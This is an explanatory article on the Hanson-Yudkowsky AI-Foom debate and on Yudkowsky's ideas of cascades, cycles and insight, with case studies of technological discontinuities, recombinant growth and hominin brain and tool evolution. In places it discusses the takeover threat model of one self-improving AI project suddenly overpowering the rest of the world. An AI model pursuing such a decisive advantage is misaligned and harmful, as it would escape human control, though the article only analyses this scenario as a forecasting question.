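# Cascades, cycles and insight as explanations of sudden jumps in technological progress

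## The 2008 debate and the ideas behind it

Cascades, cycles and insight are three explanations of why technological progress, usually gradual, sometimes seems to jump. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed them in November 2008, during a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson about the future of artificial intelligence. Both men wanted to know what had caused past jumps and whether AI could cause another. They looked at much the same events (the first living things, the human brain, farming, the Industrial Revolution) but formed different expectations, partly because they disagreed about causes and partly because they measured different things.

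### Two forecasts

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy and worked for nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

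Hanson also thought change could be very fast. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a June 2008 article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, he guessed that the best route to human-level machines within a century was whole brain emulation, which means scanning one person's brain down to the parts of each neuron, modelling how each part turns inputs into outputs, and running the model on a computer. Firms could copy such workers far faster than parents and schools can produce human ones. The cost of each copy would fall along with the cost of computing, and a faster-growing economy would put more money into better computers. World output, which Hanson took to be doubling about every 15 years, might then take between a week and a month to double.

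He doubted that any one group would capture most of the gains. He expected most improvements to emulations to be small and to come from many sources, and he expected news of them to leak. He found it hard to see how the leading project could stay much more than a year ahead of its rivals.

Yudkowsky instead imagined programmers writing an AI directly, without copying a brain. At some point the AI would become good enough at programming to improve its own code, including the code that does the improving. He credited the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good. In this scenario, a single project could gain a lead over the rest of the world before others could catch up.

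On 18 November 2008 Hanson listed many points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and would have almost unprecedented impact, and both thought long historical trends were suggestive but not strong evidence. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

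*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes Hanson's position as a gradual revolution spread over decades and Yudkowsky's as a very fast one lasting between a few hours and a few years. This is fair to Yudkowsky, but in Hanson's case "gradual" describes the way many inventors build on one another's work better than it describes an economy that doubles every month.

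### The course of the exchange

By 2008 the disagreement was already ten years old. In September 1998, Hanson asked on a mailing list where Yudkowsky's estimates of superfast growth came from, if not from analogy with other processes by which intelligence grows. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, answered in effect that he had designed the AI and was reporting how he thought it would work.

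In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson dates the blog debate from June to December 2008. It took place on Overcoming Bias, which he and Yudkowsky then shared. Hanson posted his reading of history on 20 June, Yudkowsky replied with his own in *Optimization and the Singularity* on 23 June, and Hanson answered the same day.

The main round began on 12 November. Hanson asked readers to imagine a firm called UberTool, which would keep improving the tools it used to improve its tools until it could enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky spent much of the next two weeks writing about the history of life. On 23 November he posted an imaginary argument about whether newly evolved human brains could ever design things faster than natural selection. The character who argues that they could gives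 many possible reasons, including a critical threshold, a feedback loop and a steep run of easy improvements, but admits that these are hard to separate.

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight...*, which Yudkowsky posted the next day, is his attempt to sort that heap. The sequel, "...Recursion, Magic", followed on 25 November. Between them the two posts name five sources of discontinuity, which here means progress that runs far ahead of what the earlier trend predicted and arrives in a short time:

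- A cascade is a chain in which one advance makes different further advances possible or easier.
- A cycle is a repeatable process whose output goes back in as input.
- An insight is a piece of knowledge that lowers the cost of solving a whole range of problems.
- Recursion is an optimization process improving the machinery that does its own optimizing.
- "Magic" is a half-joking name for feats that a smarter mind may find and that lesser minds cannot foresee.

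Yudkowsky called the list "somewhat ad-hoc", and the categories overlap, since he suggested thinking of a cycle as a very regular kind of cascade. It still makes sense to treat cascades, cycles and insight together, because all three have happened many times and can be tested against the historical record. Recursion in the full sense would need a mind that rebuilds itself, and Yudkowsky conceded that people have little experience with that to go on.

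Neither man persuaded the other. They debated again, in person, in 2011. Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs, and Hanson disagreed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has since taken up much of the gradualist case, adding new arguments and leaving out the emulations, which look less likely to come first now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain scanning. The wider split remained in August 2026, when a self-described sceptic reported in Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* that those who expect a radical discontinuity and those who do not had failed to convince each other.

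### Searching for designs

Yudkowsky's account depends on the idea of an optimization process, which is anything that reliably finds rare good designs among many possible ones. His example in *Optimization and the Singularity* is a car. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange a car's parts make a working car, and a random arrangement would almost certainly not roll, yet factories produce working cars every day. Human thought can find such rare designs. Natural selection can too, although in its case "good" means only good at leaving copies.

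The rarity is measured in bits, and each bit halves the share of random tries that would do as well. A blind search would find a 40-bit design about once in a trillion attempts, since 2^40 is roughly 1.1 trillion. Yudkowsky used that figure to describe the universe before life. Given a trillion samples, blind chance could produce a 40-bit arrangement somewhere, but nobody should expect it to produce a thousand-bit one anywhere.

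Life added a way of building on success. A star that happened to burn longer did nothing to make the next star better. But the first molecule that copied itself did so imperfectly, and some of the faulty copies turned out to copy themselves better than the original. These became common and produced faulty copies of their own, so the search continued from its latest success.

The search neighbourhood of such a search is the set of designs it can reach by small changes to those already found. For example, a cook adjusting a soup can add more salt, simmer it longer or use leeks instead of onions, each of which is one step from the present recipe. Bread is more than one step away, so a cook who makes one small change at a time, and keeps it only if the soup improves, may never arrive at bread even if the family would prefer it.

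In a post of 21 November, Yudkowsky split the speed of any such search into three parts. The first is the slope of the neighbourhood, meaning how many of the nearby changes are improvements and how large they are. The second is resources, which for the cook means pots and hours and for a species means the number of living animals that can carry mutations. The third is efficiency, or how much searching a given amount of resources allows. These parts can change independently. Yudkowsky guessed that the speed of evolution rises only with the logarithm of the population when the population is too small to try every mutation in every generation, so going from a thousand animals to a million would only double the speed. He said he was eyeballing this and had not done the mathematics, so the exact curve deserves little weight. But the guess helps explain how he could regard a huge increase in numbers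 as a small increase in inventive power.

He also distinguished the object level, which is what gets designed, from the meta level, which is what does the designing. In the kitchen, the soups are on the object level, and the cook's method of tasting, comparing and remembering is on the meta level. Improving one soup affects only that soup, but if the cook starts writing down every attempt, every later soup may benefit.

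In biology, a cat belongs to the object level, while the process of mutation, recombination and reproduction that produced it belongs to the meta level. That process is far simpler than a cat and has hardly ever changed. Yudkowsky's standard example of a change to it is sex, which let natural selection combine genes from two parents. He attributed most of what appears in the history of life to the object level, where one innovation makes the next possible while the process that designs them stays the same. Recursion enters his argument with AI, because an AI that could rewrite its own way of thinking would remove the separation between the two levels.

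### Output and its growth

Hanson's vocabulary comes from the study of economic growth. Productivity is the amount of output that a given amount of input yields. Yudkowsky, teasing economists, described a worker who uses a potato and an hour of labour to make a potato clock, then sells it for two potatoes. Repeating this all day produces many clocks but leaves productivity unchanged. If the worker finds a way to make two clocks an hour, labour productivity doubles.

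Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage in each period, as money does in a savings account with fixed interest. At 5% a year, 100 pounds becomes 105 after one year and 110.25 after two, because the second year's interest is calculated on 105 pounds. The balance doubles about every 14 years, and this constant interval is called the doubling time. For a yearly growth rate g, written as a fraction, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm.

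Doubling times make very different economies easy to compare. Hanson's figure of 15 years for the modern world corresponds to growth of about 4.7% a year, and his figure of some 900 years for the long age of farming corresponds to less than 0.1%. As a rough illustration of his forecast, an economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,100-fold in a year.

He arrived at it by assuming that the next speed-up would resemble those that came with farming and industry, each of which had multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three months and three weeks, but the IEEE Spectrum article gives a month and a week, so his figures seem somewhat fast.

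### Two yardsticks

Hanson and Yudkowsky interpreted the same history using different measures. Hanson described it in terms of population, output and the use of resources, and mostly took no position on which inventions were behind the changes. Yudkowsky tried to track what he called the "production of improbable patterns", meaning how quickly the world was accumulating designs that chance would never have produced.

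One would usually expect these to rise together, since better designs tend to feed more people, but one can rise while the other falls. Yudkowsky's example was a wolf population that shrinks as natural selection produces a better hunter. Suppose a new breed hunts 20% better than the old one but burns 10% more energy each day. In a valley with a fixed supply of rabbits, it will drive out the old breed, and the rabbits that used to feed 110 wolves will now feed about 100.

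He extended the point to the beginnings of life. If a few dozen modern cells replaced several tons of the first primitive replicators, the mass of living matter on Earth would collapse, but the search for good designs would have jumped ahead by billions of years, and the lost mass would return after a handful of doublings. Conversely, twice as many people making the same potato clocks in the same way would double output without adding a new design.

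Hanson's measure can be checked against data, because economic historians have estimated world output as far back as 7,000 years ago, but it doesn't explain what caused the growth. Yudkowsky complained that a series of growth rates doesn't show whether a given innovation affected the process that produced later ones. He wanted to measure that process itself, but nobody has a way to do so. His closest approximation was the time a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change, which is hard to determine from fossils. Hanson told him that if he could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he had better have some other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky answered that this depended on how much he meant to rely on them. He said that forecasting the next doubling time requires a close fit to data, while a rough judgement that things should speed up requires much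 less.

What counts as a leap still depends on the measure chosen. Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, citing OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. But they think it extremely unlikely that growth in advanced economies will pass 10% a year in the next 10 to 15 years, and offer 4 to 5% as a more reasonable guess. At 4.5%, an economy takes nearly 16 years to double.

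## What counts as a discontinuity

Even people who agree on what to measure can disagree about whether it jumped, because the word "discontinuity" covers several different kinds of change.

### Four kinds of abrupt change

A jump in level is a one-off gain. Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year, gains an extra 100 units in a single year, and then goes back to rising by 2. From then on it stays 100 units above its old path.

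A growth-rate change makes the path steeper. If a quantity starts rising by 12 units a year instead of 2, it is only 10 units ahead of the old path after one year, but 100 ahead after ten years and 1,000 after a century. Something like this happened to the land speed record when jet-powered cars arrived. According to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of case studies from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, the record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164. Yet no record was more than ten years ahead of the average pace of all the records before it.

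Sometimes a technology improves steadily but is useless for a given purpose until it crosses a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of flying the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. But a plane needed a range of some 1,600 miles to compete with a liner. In 1919 a modified bomber crossed nonstop in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Planes had been gaining speed and range for 16 years, but the speed record for crossing the ocean jumped all at once, when a plane first had the range to cross it.

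Finally, a change can look abrupt simply because the observations are far apart. A rise that takes forty years looks like a sudden jump on a chart with one point per century. People can also experience gradual progress as sudden. European shipbuilders improved their ships over many generations, but the Aztecs had seen none of the earlier models, so they encountered all the improvements at once.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an online essay, distinguishes discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress, because people often confuse the two. If world growth rose smoothly until the economy was doubling every month, life would change extremely fast, but each month's output would be close to what people expected from the previous months.

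### Counting in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by the number of years of past progress that arrived at once. For a trend that rises by a fixed amount each year, the formula in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* comes to this:

size in years = (new level − last level) ÷ past gain per year − years since the last level

In the group's example, progress had been running at 2 units a year and the last record was 600 units. Five years later, a new development reached 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

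For an exponential trend, the calculation uses percentage growth instead of fixed amounts. If the quantity in the example had been growing by a third of one per cent a year, which is also 2 units at a level of 600, it would have taken about 86 years to reach 800, and the discontinuity would be 81 years.

Subtracting the elapsed time excludes progress that only catches a field up to its old trend. If a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, the formula gives zero. The result also depends as much on the old trend as on the new invention. If progress had been running at 20 units a year, the same leap from 600 to 800 would have been ten years' progress in five, a discontinuity of only five years. A very high figure can therefore mean either that an invention was extraordinary or that there had been little progress before it.

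AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. If the earlier points are few or scattered, almost any new point will miss the line drawn through them, so a miss is not very surprising.

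The researchers also have to judge what the old trend was. They assume it was linear or exponential unless the data clearly show something else, and lean towards exponential when in doubt. They adopt a new, faster trend only at the third point, not after one surprising record.

This last rule means that the method can count a change in growth rate alone as a jump. Suppose progress speeds up from 2 units a year to a steady 20. If someone sets a record every five years, the first record at the new rate is 100 units above the last, which is 50 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a 45-year discontinuity. If someone sets a record every year on the same path, the first is only 20 units above the last, and the discontinuity is nine years, which is too small to make the list.

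The same difficulty arises with real data. Over seven thousand years, the height of the tallest structures grew from 5 metres to 13. Egyptian builders then raised the Pyramid of Djoser to 62.5 metres, and within about a century their successors reached 146.5. Grace counts Djoser as a robust jump but not the next pyramid, at Meidum, because it was unclear what height to expect after Djoser. She thinks the change in growth rate was the more basic event and the jump was just its beginning.

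### A very large ship

The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the largest Royal Navy battleships, because it lacks a long series for ships in general. This seems a reasonable substitute, since the largest ship in the world three years earlier had been only slightly bigger than those battleships. If battleship size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of that trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight.

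But the battleships also fit a hyperbola. On a hyperbola, unlike an exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before, until the curve shoots up to infinity on a particular date. The version that AI Impacts fitted was

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants chosen to match the data. The quantity c × year + d falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869. Doubling the tonnage means cutting that quantity to an eighth, so the time left before 1869 must also fall to an eighth. The doubling that ended in 1858, with 11 years left, would have taken 77 years. The next would take less than ten years and the one after that about 14 months.

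The *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early in tonnage when measured against this curve, and 13 years early against a separate hyperbola fitted to the battleships' weight. We can infer little about the ship from these low figures. The tonnage curve predicts ships of any tonnage by 1869, so a ship of 1858 cannot be more than 11 years early, however large, and the weight curve sets a similar limit. Later events also count against both curves, since nobody built a longer ship until 1899 or one of greater gross tonnage until 1901.

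Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* uses the ship's length instead and puts the discontinuity at about 40 years, roughly the time other shipbuilders took to catch up. The catch-up time may be the most informative of these figures because it doesn't depend on guessing how a curve would have continued, but nobody could have known it in 1858.

### Explosive power and its price

With nuclear weapons, the choice of curve hardly matters. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years before nuclear weapons, the best rating rose from around 0.5 to around 2, or two doublings. The atomic bomb of 1945 had a rating of about 4,500, or 11 more doublings. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the discontinuity at around 7,000 years, and still at more than 3,000 with a straight-line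 fit or with early gunpowder left out.

This jump in power per weight differs from the jump a pile of uranium makes when it can first sustain a chain reaction. But Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons are usually thinking of the chain reaction.

The bomb's price was much less remarkable. The table gives AI Impacts' estimates, in 2014 dollars, of the price of explosive energy equivalent to one ton of TNT.

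| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bomb, including development | $111,000 |

These figures are rough because the prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive material, while those for the atomic bomb cover the whole weapon. This probably makes the older explosives look cheaper by comparison than they were. The researchers also had no long series of prices, so they couldn't calculate a discontinuity. Still, nothing here suggests that energy suddenly became cheaper in 1945, and the bomb may not have been an improvement on this measure.

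In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015), Grace questions measuring explosives by energy per pound when the aim is to blow things up cheaply. She guesses that progress is generally smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and there are plenty of small ones to find. But she thinks nuclear weapons may be an exception once delivery costs are included. One plane could carry an atomic bomb, while delivering the same energy in ordinary bombs took a fleet, and the planes and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs they dropped.

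### The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg's press, which dates from around 1439, changed the growth rate of book production more clearly than its level. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses estimates by the historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden of how many books Western Europe produced in the hundred years before each date. Output doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it. Over three centuries, it would have grown about sevenfold at the old rate and about 126-fold at the new one.

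The formula gives a discontinuity of 180 years in 1500, but it also gives one of 161 years in 900 and one of 134 years in 1200, long before Gutenberg. The data have one point per century up to 1500 and one every fifty years after that, so being a century or so ahead of the trend is not unusual, and there may have been no noticeable jump in any single year. The estimates are also uncertain, especially for manuscripts, because the historians had to work from surviving copies and apply many corrections to account for the rest.

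Book prices also don't show clearly whether the printing press was a discontinuity. English books became much cheaper after the press arrived, but prices may have fallen by a similar amount when paper replaced parchment, and the data from before 1450 consist of just 32 price quotations. AI Impacts would have preferred to measure how many pages a worker could produce in an hour. A sharp jump on that measure is quite likely, because one estimate has the labour cost of a copy falling by a factor of about 340, but nobody has the earlier data to compare it with.

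### Choosing the measure

One objection is that anyone who looks hard enough can find one measure on which progress was smooth and another on which it jumped. Part of the problem is the choice of scale, which the computer scientist Ed Felten illustrates with chess ratings in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). Under the standard Elo system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should expect to take 64% of the points. The best programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, so their ratings followed a straight line. Felten then invents "ExpElo", the exponential of the Elo rating, which predicts exactly the same results but turns the straight line into an exponential curve. Neither scale is mathematically better, but Felten prefers ordinary Elo because chess officials chose it long before anyone was arguing about AI.

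Measuring jumps in years avoids much of this. If the trend is 50 points a year, a program 250 points above it is five years ahead. In ExpElo, each year multiplies the rating by a fixed factor, and the program is ahead by five of those factors, which is still five years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports a jump of about this size for chess programs in 2007. Changing the scale doesn't change the answer as long as the trend is converted too. The answer still depends on how the trend would have continued, which people can disagree about, as with the *Great Eastern*.

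Choosing a scale for general ability is harder. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two popular charts of AI progress. One combines many test scores into an index and shows a fairly straight line. The other plots the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured in human working time, and curves steeply upwards. The essay argues that the charts show essentially the same progress on different scales, and that neither scale has units of equal size. If task length were a true measure of ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but they are much less reliable for judging how much better it is.

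Other disagreements come from measuring different things. AI Impacts calculates that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for sending a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, and Grace calculates that a ship would have been quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, and 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure standing at the time. The first figure is so high because the all-time record had risen by no more than 20% since the tallest pyramid was built.

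Some researchers no longer use performance to identify discontinuities. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, reviewed earlier claims of sudden improvement in industries such as cement, glass and airlines, and found none that was statistically reliable. They point out that in a fast-improving field, a few missing data points can make steady progress look like a leap. Instead, they search patent citations for inventions that join separate lines of work and whose ideas persist in later patents. They tested this approach on a sensor that transformed magnetic data storage, and their best method ranked the sensor's key patents near the top. The approach is closer to Yudkowsky's interest in new designs than to Hanson's interest in output, and an invention could score highly on this measure without any jump in performance.

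The best reply to the objection is that the measure should suit the decision being made. In 1945 the atomic bomb gave a quarry owner who wanted to break rock cheaply no reason to change plans, but it gave one to a general defending a city, because a single plane getting through could now destroy the city. One commenter on Christiano's *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests measuring the time needed to destroy each target instead of energy per dollar. Christiano thinks that atomic bombs cost about as much as conventional explosives at first, but that a four-year lead in making them might still have been decisive in a war. Other commenters doubt that it would have been. The United States had such a lead, from July 1945 to August 1949, but as late as 1948 it had fewer than a hundred bombs and only slow bombers to carry them.

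Smooth measures can still be useful for forecasting, but only if someone could have picked them out in advance. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the fastest plane on the list in 1945 reached 288. As Grace notes, anyone who saw rockets gaining speed faster than planes could have predicted that the record would jump as soon as a rocket had the range.

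Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether one project could suddenly overpower everyone else, so test scores and total output are probably not the relevant measures. The closest measure that AI Impacts mentions is the share of the world's wealth held by a single entity. That share could jump while AI abilities improved smoothly, if a small lead were enough, or stay flat through a sudden leap in ability that every laboratory made at about the same time.

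## Cascades: one advance opens the way to others

A cascade can bring a jump in progress without more people or money for the search, because one advance puts different further advances within reach, and the same amount of searching then finds more. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky wrote of human evolution that "walking at a constant rate, we fell up the stairs", comparing a cascade to a flight of stairs on which anyone who falls up one stair is more likely to fall up the next.

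The advances in a cascade differ from one another, as farming differs from the writing that eventually followed it. Each advance changes the search neighbourhood. For example, an oven lets a cook make bread, and leftover bread can then be made into bread pudding. The speed of a search depends on resources, efficiency and slope, but only the slope has to change in a cascade.

### A steady search that speeds up

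Suppose a machine needs six improvements, and a team of inventors works on them at a steady pace. The first takes 100 days. Each of the others takes 5 days, but only once the one before it exists. The team has one improvement on day 100 and all six on day 125, so five of the six improvements come in the last fifth of the time.

Someone who checked only on those two days would see a large discontinuity. The last five improvements took 25 days. At the old rate of one every 100 days, they would have taken 500, so the team is 475 days ahead of the trend, even though nobody worked harder on day 101 than on day 99.

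The speed-up comes entirely from the way the improvements depend on one another. If each took 100 days regardless of the others, they would arrive evenly over 600 days. The cascade produces only a one-off jump in level if the seventh improvement takes another 100 days, because progress then falls back to its old rate. If easy improvements keep coming, the cascade changes the growth rate instead. A cascade can explain either pattern, which makes the idea useful but hard to refute.

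Luck can make the results even more lopsided. Suppose the first improvement has a 1% chance of being found each day, while the others still take 5 days each. The average wait for the first is again 100 days. But if many teams work equally hard, about 63% of them will have all six improvements by day 125, about 28% will have none, and about 8% will be somewhere in between. So a huge gap between two teams doesn't necessarily mean that one was much better at inventing.

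### Combining old ideas

In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Weitzman (1998) explained how advances open the way to others by treating new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones. The number of possible pairs among n ideas is n(n − 1)/2. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the stock more than quadruples the number of pairs.

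*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, people gain 49 ideas and have 149. Those make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and 1% of the new ones brings the total to 210. Later rounds give 319 ideas, then 607, then 1,939, then almost 19,000. The first few rounds look like ordinary exponential growth of 40 to 50% a round, but after that the growth rate rises with every round.

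However, somebody has to test all these pairs. Going from 607 ideas to 1,939 requires testing 133,200 new pairs, and the next round requires about 1.7 million. Weitzman's main point was that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to come up with possible new ideas than by our ability to work them into usable form. If people can test only 6,000 pairs a round, they will find about 60 useful ideas a round, however many pairs remain untested.

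This is an important difference from Yudkowsky's cascade. In the six-improvement example, constant search effort produces faster progress because good designs become easier to find. In the example with pairs, the success rate stays at 1%, so constant effort produces constant progress, and progress explodes only if the amount of testing does too. Having more combinations to try helps people with a fixed amount of time only if they can guess which to try first.

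Even unlimited testing might not lead to an explosion. *Recipes and Economic Growth*, by the economist Charles Jones, considers combinations of any size. With n ingredients there are 2^n possible recipes, because each ingredient can be in or out. But suppose recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, in which very good recipes are much rarer than good ones. The best of N recipes is then about ln N times as good as the average one. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, the best about 7 times as good as average. Twenty ingredients make over a million, but the best is only about 14 times as good. The quality of the best recipe therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of ingredients, so if that number rises by a steady percentage each year, quality does too.

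Recombination might even be a distraction. Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, asks whether it crowds out fundamentally new ideas and slows progress.

Some inventions lead to far more new inventions than others. A general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, is used by many industries and improves through that use. Improving it encourages people to invent things that run on it, and those inventions encourage further improvements. But this cascade can stall even when the next step is within reach. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, argue that ordinary buying and selling will bring "too little, too late" innovation on both sides. An engine maker may see no point in developing a lighter engine until someone designs a vehicle for it, while the vehicle designer waits for the lighter engine. Each side also has trouble forecasting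 what the other will develop.

### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's main example of a cascade is the human brain. By his figure, humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material, yet only humans have languages, laws and cities. He guessed that our ancestors first became better at modelling other minds, which helped them model their own. They could then put one thought inside another, which made language possible. Language led to politics, and politics favoured people who could outwit their rivals, which led people to prefer witty mates.

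He ended the list with "or something" because fossils make it hard to tell what happened in what order, or why. He claimed only that many improvements followed from one another in the human line and that the chain never started in chimpanzees, without committing to these particular links.

The argument depends on how recently the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Both have evolved for the few million years since, but only the human line gained this whole series of improvements. If the improvements had been independent, we would expect chimpanzees to have gained some of them. A chain that happened to start in only one line would explain the difference, just as luck can leave one team of inventors with six improvements and another with none.

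But a few million years may not be a short time for evolution. One estimate puts the split at 7.43 million years ago, or about 300,000 generations of 25 years each. Nobody knows how many improvements to a brain natural selection usually makes in that time, so it is hard to say whether our ancestors' brains improved surprisingly fast. The two lines also faced different foods, dangers and climates, which might explain why natural selection favored larger brains in only one of them.

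### What skulls show

Fossils preserve the size of the space inside the skull, though not intelligence itself. The earliest hominins (humans and the extinct species closer to us than to chimpanzees) had brains of around 350 millilitres, according to the review *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. The average for our own species peaked at 1,499 millilitres late in the Old Stone Age, after a little over two doublings in about seven million years.

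*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether brains grew gradually within species or in bursts when new species appeared. The researchers collected brain volumes for 285 fossil individuals and compared each individual's date and body mass with the average for its species, to separate trends within species from differences between species.

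The data lacked body-mass estimates for 184 individuals, and experts disagree about which species some individuals belonged to. The researchers therefore made 1,000 versions of the data, each with different plausible values, and analysed them with 1,000 plausible family trees.

Brains grew relative to body mass over time within species. The number of times a line had split into new species made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that brains grew in short bursts as species formed. Growth was faster in later species. It was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, an early hominin with a small brain, and fastest in Neanderthals.

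Miller, Barton and Nunn had already found signs of acceleration in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019), which compares whole species. Their best model combined acceleration with a trend towards larger brains. On AICc, a measure of fit adjusted for complexity, it scored 5.8 points better than a model with a steady trend. It scored only 1.5 points better than a model with acceleration alone, which is too small a difference to choose confidently between the two.

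We would expect a cascade to produce accelerating growth, although in this case the growth was spread over millions of years. Püschel and colleagues note that it fits theories in which brain size and culture, technology, language or social life reinforced each other. But it would also fit a climate that gradually made large brains more useful, and they suggest adding climate to future versions of the analysis.

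Other researchers think brain size grew in steps rather than along the smooth curve that Püschel and colleagues describe. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined data from fourteen studies and grouped the fossils into 100,000-year periods. Brain size stayed fairly stable from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, levelled off again, and then grew from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. The review of skull volumes also reports frequent periods without growth. A single cascade would explain this pattern less well, unless it stalled for the 800,000 years between the two periods of growth.

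Gingerich's results better support Yudkowsky's claim that natural selection did not speed up during human evolution. Gingerich estimates that average brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation (a standard deviation measures how much individuals differ), almost the same as the typical change biologists observe in living species. If every step had been in the same direction, 300,000 generations would have added up to an impossible 45,000 standard deviations, so most of the steps must have cancelled out. The periods of growth were therefore unusual because more steps went in the same direction, and the steps need not have been larger. This fits the idea of a steady search on a steeper slope, but brain size is only a rough measure of how well a brain is designed.

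Natural selection may also not have favoured large brains for their own sake, although the links about outwitting rivals might suggest that it did. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model that reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, brain size became genetically linked to the development of egg-producing follicles in the ovaries, so selection for the follicles also produced larger brains. This genetic link arose when individuals faced a difficult environment and seemed to have a culture that built on itself. The model can show only that this could have happened, but if it did, culture still helped brains to grow, though indirectly, by helping to create the genetic link.

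### What stone tools show

Stone tools are a more direct record of invention. They also bear on cumulative culture, in which people build on what earlier generations learned until they have skills that nobody could invent alone. Researchers often compare it to a ratchet, because each generation keeps the gains of the last. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* lists several ways such a culture can produce something new, including chaining old elements together and recombining them, as in Weitzman's model.

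In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) measured a tool's complexity by the number of different techniques needed to make it, such as striking a stone with a hard hammer, turning it between blows and grinding an edge. They worked from published descriptions of archaeological finds and a list of 33 possible techniques, set out in Paige and Perreault (2023), *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*.

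They then asked how complex a tool could be without cumulative culture. For comparison, they used other primates' tools and experiments in which beginners made stone tools or people struck stones at random. In the earlier dissertation *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022), Paige counted six steps in how some chimpanzees prepare sticks for catching termites, and five in the longest sequence that random striking produced.

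Hominins made stone tools in one to six steps between 3.3 and 1.8 million years ago, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). They used four to seven steps until about 600,000 years ago, and five to eighteen after that. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins probably depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago.

The whole rise was still very slow by human standards, taking some 20,000 generations. In Paige's earlier data, the longest sequence had reached nine steps by about 500,000 years ago and fifteen by the end of the last ice age, about 12,000 years ago. The figures of eighteen or nineteen come from the period since then, when farming villages in some places could support specialist toolmakers.

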